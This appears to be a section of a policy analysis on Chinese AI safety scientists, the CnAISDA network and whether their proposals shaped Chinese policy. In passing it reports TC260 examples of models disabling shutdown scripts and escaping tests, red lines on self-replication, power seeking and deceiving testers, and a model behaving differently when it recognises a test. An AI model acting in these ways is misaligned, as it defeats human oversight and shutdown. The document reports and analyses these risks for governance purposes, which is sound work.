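Chinese academics often have more political access than their job titles suggest. Singer and colleagues describe them as main channels for policy ideas, and some advise senior Party leaders. Xue Lan is the best example among the signatories. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's advisory committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi appears to sit on the same committee.

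Such a post lets Xue propose ideas to officials, who are free to ignore them. Most advice of this kind is private, so outsiders can't tell whether he has ever recommended registering training runs or, if he did, how officials responded.

Fu Ying's access comes from her diplomatic career. She rose to vice minister of foreign affairs, making her one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history. The Tsinghua centre she later led has run a dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In a September 2026 report published in The Straits Times as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Reuters said the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions and that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI. Some of the officials who would handle an agreement therefore work in Fu's old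 ministry. But neither government has publicly endorsed the latest proposals from the dialogue's participants, which include a hotline for military AI incidents.

The scientists also met senior officials after two of their own meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, they presented the red lines to officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials were enthusiastic. Theirs is the only account of that reaction, and it names no official or ministry.

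Lee's company joined the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. The Beijing meeting may have influenced that decision, but MiniMax signed at the same time, and nobody from MiniMax is on the first four lists of signatories.

After the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the scientists again met senior officials and technology executives. The organisers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers what the scientists told the officials, but not how the officials responded.

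A meeting that same month is better documented, because Chinese officials published their own account of it. Shortly before the WAIC conference, Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, met Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft senior adviser Craig Mundie. Concordia AI quotes Chen as saying that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety" and that the group could help build a global governance framework. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

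Neither official account specifies which risks they discussed. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, because he talked about it so much in public that week. The meeting with Chen shows that Yao can reach a Politburo member in person. Chen may also have wanted to meet Hinton because he is a Nobel laureate and this seems to have been his first visit to China.

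### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in late 2023, giving Chinese experts a model to copy. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who had signed the Oxford statement, spoke on a panel about AI safety. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese panellists responded to his comments by welcoming the idea of a Chinese institute.

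A month later, the Party's leadership called for "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying the risks. An official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which have little to do with the dialogues. But a senior official from Jiangsu province later called in the People's Daily for research on frontier safety technology and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Some people took the decision as a sign that the leadership cared about the most advanced AI.

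Several months of rumours and rival bids followed. In September 2024, Zeng showed a United Nations audience a slide naming a Chinese network that resembled a safety institute. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. MIRI wrongly dates its founding to June 2025. Xue's Tsinghua institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the launch.

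CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. MIRI lists Xue, Zeng and Yao among the network's leaders. Fu isn't on its website, but she has been its most prominent public advocate. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry and has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests, to balance the members who care most about safety.

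The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while assuring officials at home that development came first.

Fu wrote at the time of the launch that the network had government support, but she no longer held a government post. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told an audience at WAIC that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the planning agency might be the backer. Huo's appearance fits that guess, though "the government" could mean almost any department.

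Huo's remark is a useful endorsement of CnAISDA, but it doesn't give the network any authority to inspect a company's models.

### What has CnAISDA achieved?

The network's first major public activity after its launch was a three-hour session at WAIC on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI, none of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on AI safety before. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened the session. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned about the misuse of advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

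At the same session, CnAISDA launched the expanded company safety commitments. Five more companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms firm ZTE, had joined, bringing the total to 22. CAICT had also collected 43 common ways of carrying out the commitments, but the short summaries it published were too general to show how any one company tests its models.

Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that this conference would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They wanted to see how seriously China's top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety, and whether concrete commitments followed. By that standard, the result was mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. Commitments did follow, but they set no level of risk at which a company must stop.

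Singer and colleagues' study for the Carnegie Endowment is the most detailed account of the network's limits. They found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website seemed to be only in English. It didn't test models itself, although several of its members did. They judged that its experts held a minority position in policy circles that cared mostly about development and competitiveness.

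Even so, they called the network a significant victory for people who had spent years warning about catastrophic risks. They left open whether its leaders could turn their new standing into domestic policy. Part of their assessment now looks dated, because Chinese officials have said much more about loss of control since June 2025. Their doubts about binding rules have held up better, since a Chinese company can still train a dangerous model for its own use without telling the government.

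### Did official texts come before or after the statements?

If the signatories influenced policy, official texts should have moved towards their demands after they published them. The Oxford statement can't have caused two apparent successes, the filing rules and the Global AI Governance Initiative, because both came out before it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) shows that the Foreign Ministry was already supporting both an international institution and a testing system based on levels of risk.

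Beijing may have influenced the scientists on the international institution, rather than the reverse, since they proposed multilateral institutions only in March 2024, after Beijing had raised the idea. Some Chinese signatories may have found it easier to support a proposal that their own government had partly made.

| Demand | Official position before Oxford | Fuller demand by the scientists | Later official step | Did policy move closer? |
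|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | People must be able to stop AI (July 2023) | Five red lines (March 2024) | TC260 describes self-replication and power seeking (September 2024), then deception of testers (September 2026) | Yes on the dangers, no on absolute limits |
| Registration | Filing of public services (July 2023) | Registration of large training runs (March 2024) | Registration of exports of very large models (October 2026) | In form, but for a different purpose |
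| International institution | UN discussions on an institution (October 2023) | A body for national safety authorities (September 2024) | Agreement to establish WAICO (July 2026) | There is now an agreed institution, but its tasks are mostly about development |
| Emergency preparedness | "Rapid and effective response" to risks (October 2023) | A global contingency plan (September 2024) | Politburo session on risk warning and emergency response (April 2025) | Yes, in general terms |

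The first TC260 framework is some of the better evidence that the signatories influence policy. It came out six months after the Beijing statement, and its drafters discussed AI that copies itself and seeks power, two of the five subjects in that statement. Sheehan and Singer see the next version, released two months after the Shanghai dialogue, as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treat the framework as a guide to how technical experts and policy advisers in China think. Scientists would influence such a text more easily than a regulation from the cyberspace regulator.

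But the drafters had plenty of other sources. China recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, four months before the Beijing meeting. TC260 also wrote about AI becoming self-aware, which isn't in the five red lines, so its drafters must have taken at least some material from elsewhere.

The Politburo session of April 2025 is the most senior case of possible influence. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought this might show CnAISDA's leaders influencing the country's top officials. Seven months earlier, the Venice signatories had made emergency preparedness one of their main themes. This overlap is fairly weak evidence of influence, though, because governments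 need monitoring and emergency plans for many dangers. The Party's 2024 decision had already grouped AI safety with pandemics and cybersecurity.

The scientist who briefed the Politburo that day was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He isn't on the IDAIS lists for Oxford, Beijing, Venice or Shanghai. At WAIC three months later, he said AI was showing a capacity for self-improvement. He warned that once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also thought the race among companies and countries to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight.

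In September 2026, TC260 urged people to watch whether AI's self-improvement would exceed what humans can predict and control. This wording is very similar to Zheng's warning and less like the Beijing red line, which would forbid self-improvement without human approval. The phrase may be too common to identify a source. Even so, worries about loss of control can reach Chinese policy through scientists who have never signed an IDAIS statement.

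The export rules of October 2026 use a compute threshold, like the one the Beijing signatories suggested for registration, but officials who wanted to control technology exports are more likely to have borrowed it from American rules than from a scientists' statement. The signatories never gave a number. The rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, the same number the Biden administration used in its 2023 executive order, which required developers to report large training runs.

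A fair test must also count cases where policy moved away from the scientists or ignored them. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement, the Shanghai Declaration replaced the Foreign Ministry's "institution" with a vaguer "mechanism". In July 2025, the day after two CAICT staff signed a statement calling for red lines, CAICT and CnAISDA launched company commitments that included none. The gap over a new international body did narrow, but partly because the scientists stopped asking for one in London.

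### Why the order of events proves so little

Officials and scientists may be reacting to the same events. TC260's 2026 examples of models that disabled shutdown scripts or escaped from tests came from industry reports. Its experts could have become worried about deception from reading those reports, even if the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai had never happened.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Global AI Governance Action Plan the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. Official documents take time to prepare, so officials must have agreed most of the text before the scientists finished theirs. Timing is also weak evidence of influence in the case of the US–China incident channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recommended such a channel on 31 August 2026, and the two governments announced one less than four weeks later, but they had already discussed it.

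Some matches between the scientists' requests and official documents will be coincidences, because Chinese authorities publish many AI documents and the scientists have made dozens of requests. Where the same people contribute to both, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT could have brought the scientists' ideas to their ministry or, equally, the ministry's concerns to the Shanghai meeting.

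Distinctive wording would be stronger evidence than dates, and there is one good example. When CnAISDA launched in February 2025, it presented a short initiative, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. The Chinese text says the international community should understand the most advanced AI systems and have the means to curb the "distribution and operation" (分发和运营) of dangerous models. Eleven months earlier, the Beijing signatories had asked for governments to have much the same knowledge and the same powers over distribution and operation. The initiative also calls for scientific consensus on red lines and, in English, for "early warning thresholds", a central idea of the Venice statement. The Chinese version is weaker here because it mentions early warning but not thresholds.

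The founders combined these ideas with official language, making the United Nations the central platform and using the formula "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". The same formula appears in the WAICO agreement, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories are probably most effective when they take an idea from an international meeting, make it sound familiar to Chinese officials and give it to an organisation the government supports. But CnAISDA isn't a state body, and no state document cited here repeats the distinctive phrase.

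The evidence is stronger still when an official names a source, as Huo did in his speech at WAIC. He praised the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The law holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had presented it a year earlier, along with a proposal for yellow and red lines. So at least one official at the planning agency was paying attention to scientists close to the dialogues, though he chose an idea that doesn't require anyone to stop.

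Future policy may show the scientists' influence more clearly. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati asked whether Xi's July 2026 speech would lead to more technical safety research or just tighter control of the industry. The scientists have asked for more research since their first meeting, so a large new state programme to study deception or verification would be easier to trace to them than another sentence about human control.

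### Do they speak for Chinese scientists?

The 25 Chinese signatories of the first four statements could have influence without being typical of their profession.

Sixteen Chinese scientific societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance with a rather different programme on 13 April 2026, four days before the London meeting began. The societies cover fields such as automation, electronics, computer science and AI, and are affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* reports that the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association coordinated the work.

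The societies agree with the IDAIS signatories that AI's risks cross borders and that scientists should cooperate to prevent them. They want security to be the baseline for research and governance. But they emphasize equality between countries much more than the signatories do. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, the societies want all countries to participate equally in AI research and governance, and they "strictly oppose technological hegemony". They also object to academic barriers, "small circles" and unreasonable monopolies.

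China Daily adds that the societies want AI development to respect differences in countries' histories, social systems and development paths. This would be hard to reconcile with the Beijing statement's demand that national regulators adopt matching requirements. None of the three news reports mentions red lines, registration or penalties for governments. Cui Yong, one of the experts CADE quotes, was worried about criminals using AI, personal data moving across borders, and who is responsible for automated decisions.

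The societies also had a recent grievance. In late March, CAST and several scientific groups had announced a boycott of a leading international AI conference, whose organizers had cited an American sanctions list to bar certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. Scientists who had just seen colleagues shut out would naturally want to write about barriers and equal treatment, and they might have emphasized risk more a year earlier or later.

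The societies represent many more researchers than the dialogues do, but it was their leaders who issued the initiative, under an umbrella body with close ties to the state. Ordinary members who worried more about extinction than about American sanctions had no obvious way to say so. The IDAIS signatories at least put their own names to their views. On balance, the initiative is better evidence of what China's scientific establishment wants to say in public than of what most AI researchers believe.

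A survey could help show how much weight the signatories carry inside China, but none with a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers seems to have been published. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI covered 2,778 researchers worldwide, recruited through major conferences and journals. If Chinese scientists boycott more conferences, surveys that recruit this way will reach fewer of them.

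The closest evidence is about students. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* reports the views of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. About 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. They were less keen on a pause in AI development than American adults. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated that about 51 per cent of American adults would have supported one. Some of these students will become AI researchers, but many won't, and the two universities are among the most selective in China.

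The students' optimism about AI doesn't mean they disagree with the signatories. Yao also expects enormous economic gains, and a person can believe that AI will probably do more good than harm and still want strict rules to guard against the small chance of disaster.

Zeng's research centre, the Center for Long-term AI, put a similar question to people in China. The Jamestown article reports that 27.4 per cent supported a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65 per cent wanted to pause research on all large models for six months. So Zeng's support for the 2023 pause letter was a minority position even in his own centre's poll. But almost 91 per cent agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. A question that broad is easy to agree with, because it leaves out what the framework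 would forbid and who would pay for it. The respondents also weren't specifically AI researchers.

These figures suggest that the signatories could find a lot of support for compulsory safety rules but much less for halting development. This probably suits them, because most of their demands since Oxford have been for rules, tests and delays.

### Have the ideas spread beyond the signatories?

Tsinghua scholars have kept writing about verification, though the London signatories dropped it. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, made the fullest case for it in August 2026. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that rival countries shouldn't wait until they trust each other. During the Cold War, the superpowers used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good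 intentions.

Dong thinks AI could have similar checks:

- Before a model's release, third parties would run tests that others can repeat, to see whether it can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people.
- After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.
- Cryptography would let an outsider confirm that something happened without seeing the model's weights or data.

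The Venice signatories wanted to fund research on very similar methods. Dong also accepts the main technical difficulty, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The checks would therefore have to be continuous, and independent experts would have to design them jointly.

But Dong doesn't mention the dialogues, and the arms control comparison is an obvious one for a security scholar. Dong also complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy that protect some companies and shut out others. Fu, who led the same centre, had signed a statement in Venice that relies heavily on safety cases. So the argument for verification seems to have spread more easily than the vocabulary, perhaps because American companies now use the same terms.

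In an article for Foreign Policy later that month, Xiao, the centre's deputy director, did mention the dialogues by name, as one of the places where experts already discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Xiao concludes that the main obstacles are now more political than technical, and proposes that the two governments work towards common expectations for testing before release, report incidents and consider "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A negative list resembles a red line, but it would be voluntary and would apply to what governments and others do with AI, not to what a system is able to do.

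Neither article shows that the ideas have spread widely. Both authors work at the centre Fu led, and Xiao is also deputy dean of the institute that Xue directs. They wrote in English, mainly for foreign readers, although the centre later published a Chinese translation of Xiao's article. The same argument made in Chinese by someone at the cyberspace regulator would be much stronger evidence.

Some people outside this circle have shown signs of interest. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has begun to talk publicly about artificial general intelligence and to stress long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Nobody from DeepSeek is on the first four lists of signatories. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who isn't on them either, has proposed red lines for military AI that would stop it from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or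 attack nuclear command systems. The scientists' red lines are broader and apply to any AI system. The Straits Times reports that Jiang also wants China and the United States to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Xiao wants more systematic channels between these experts and governments. Because Xiao works closely with two of the best-connected signatories, this suggests that even those signatories still depend heavily on personal contacts and occasional meetings.
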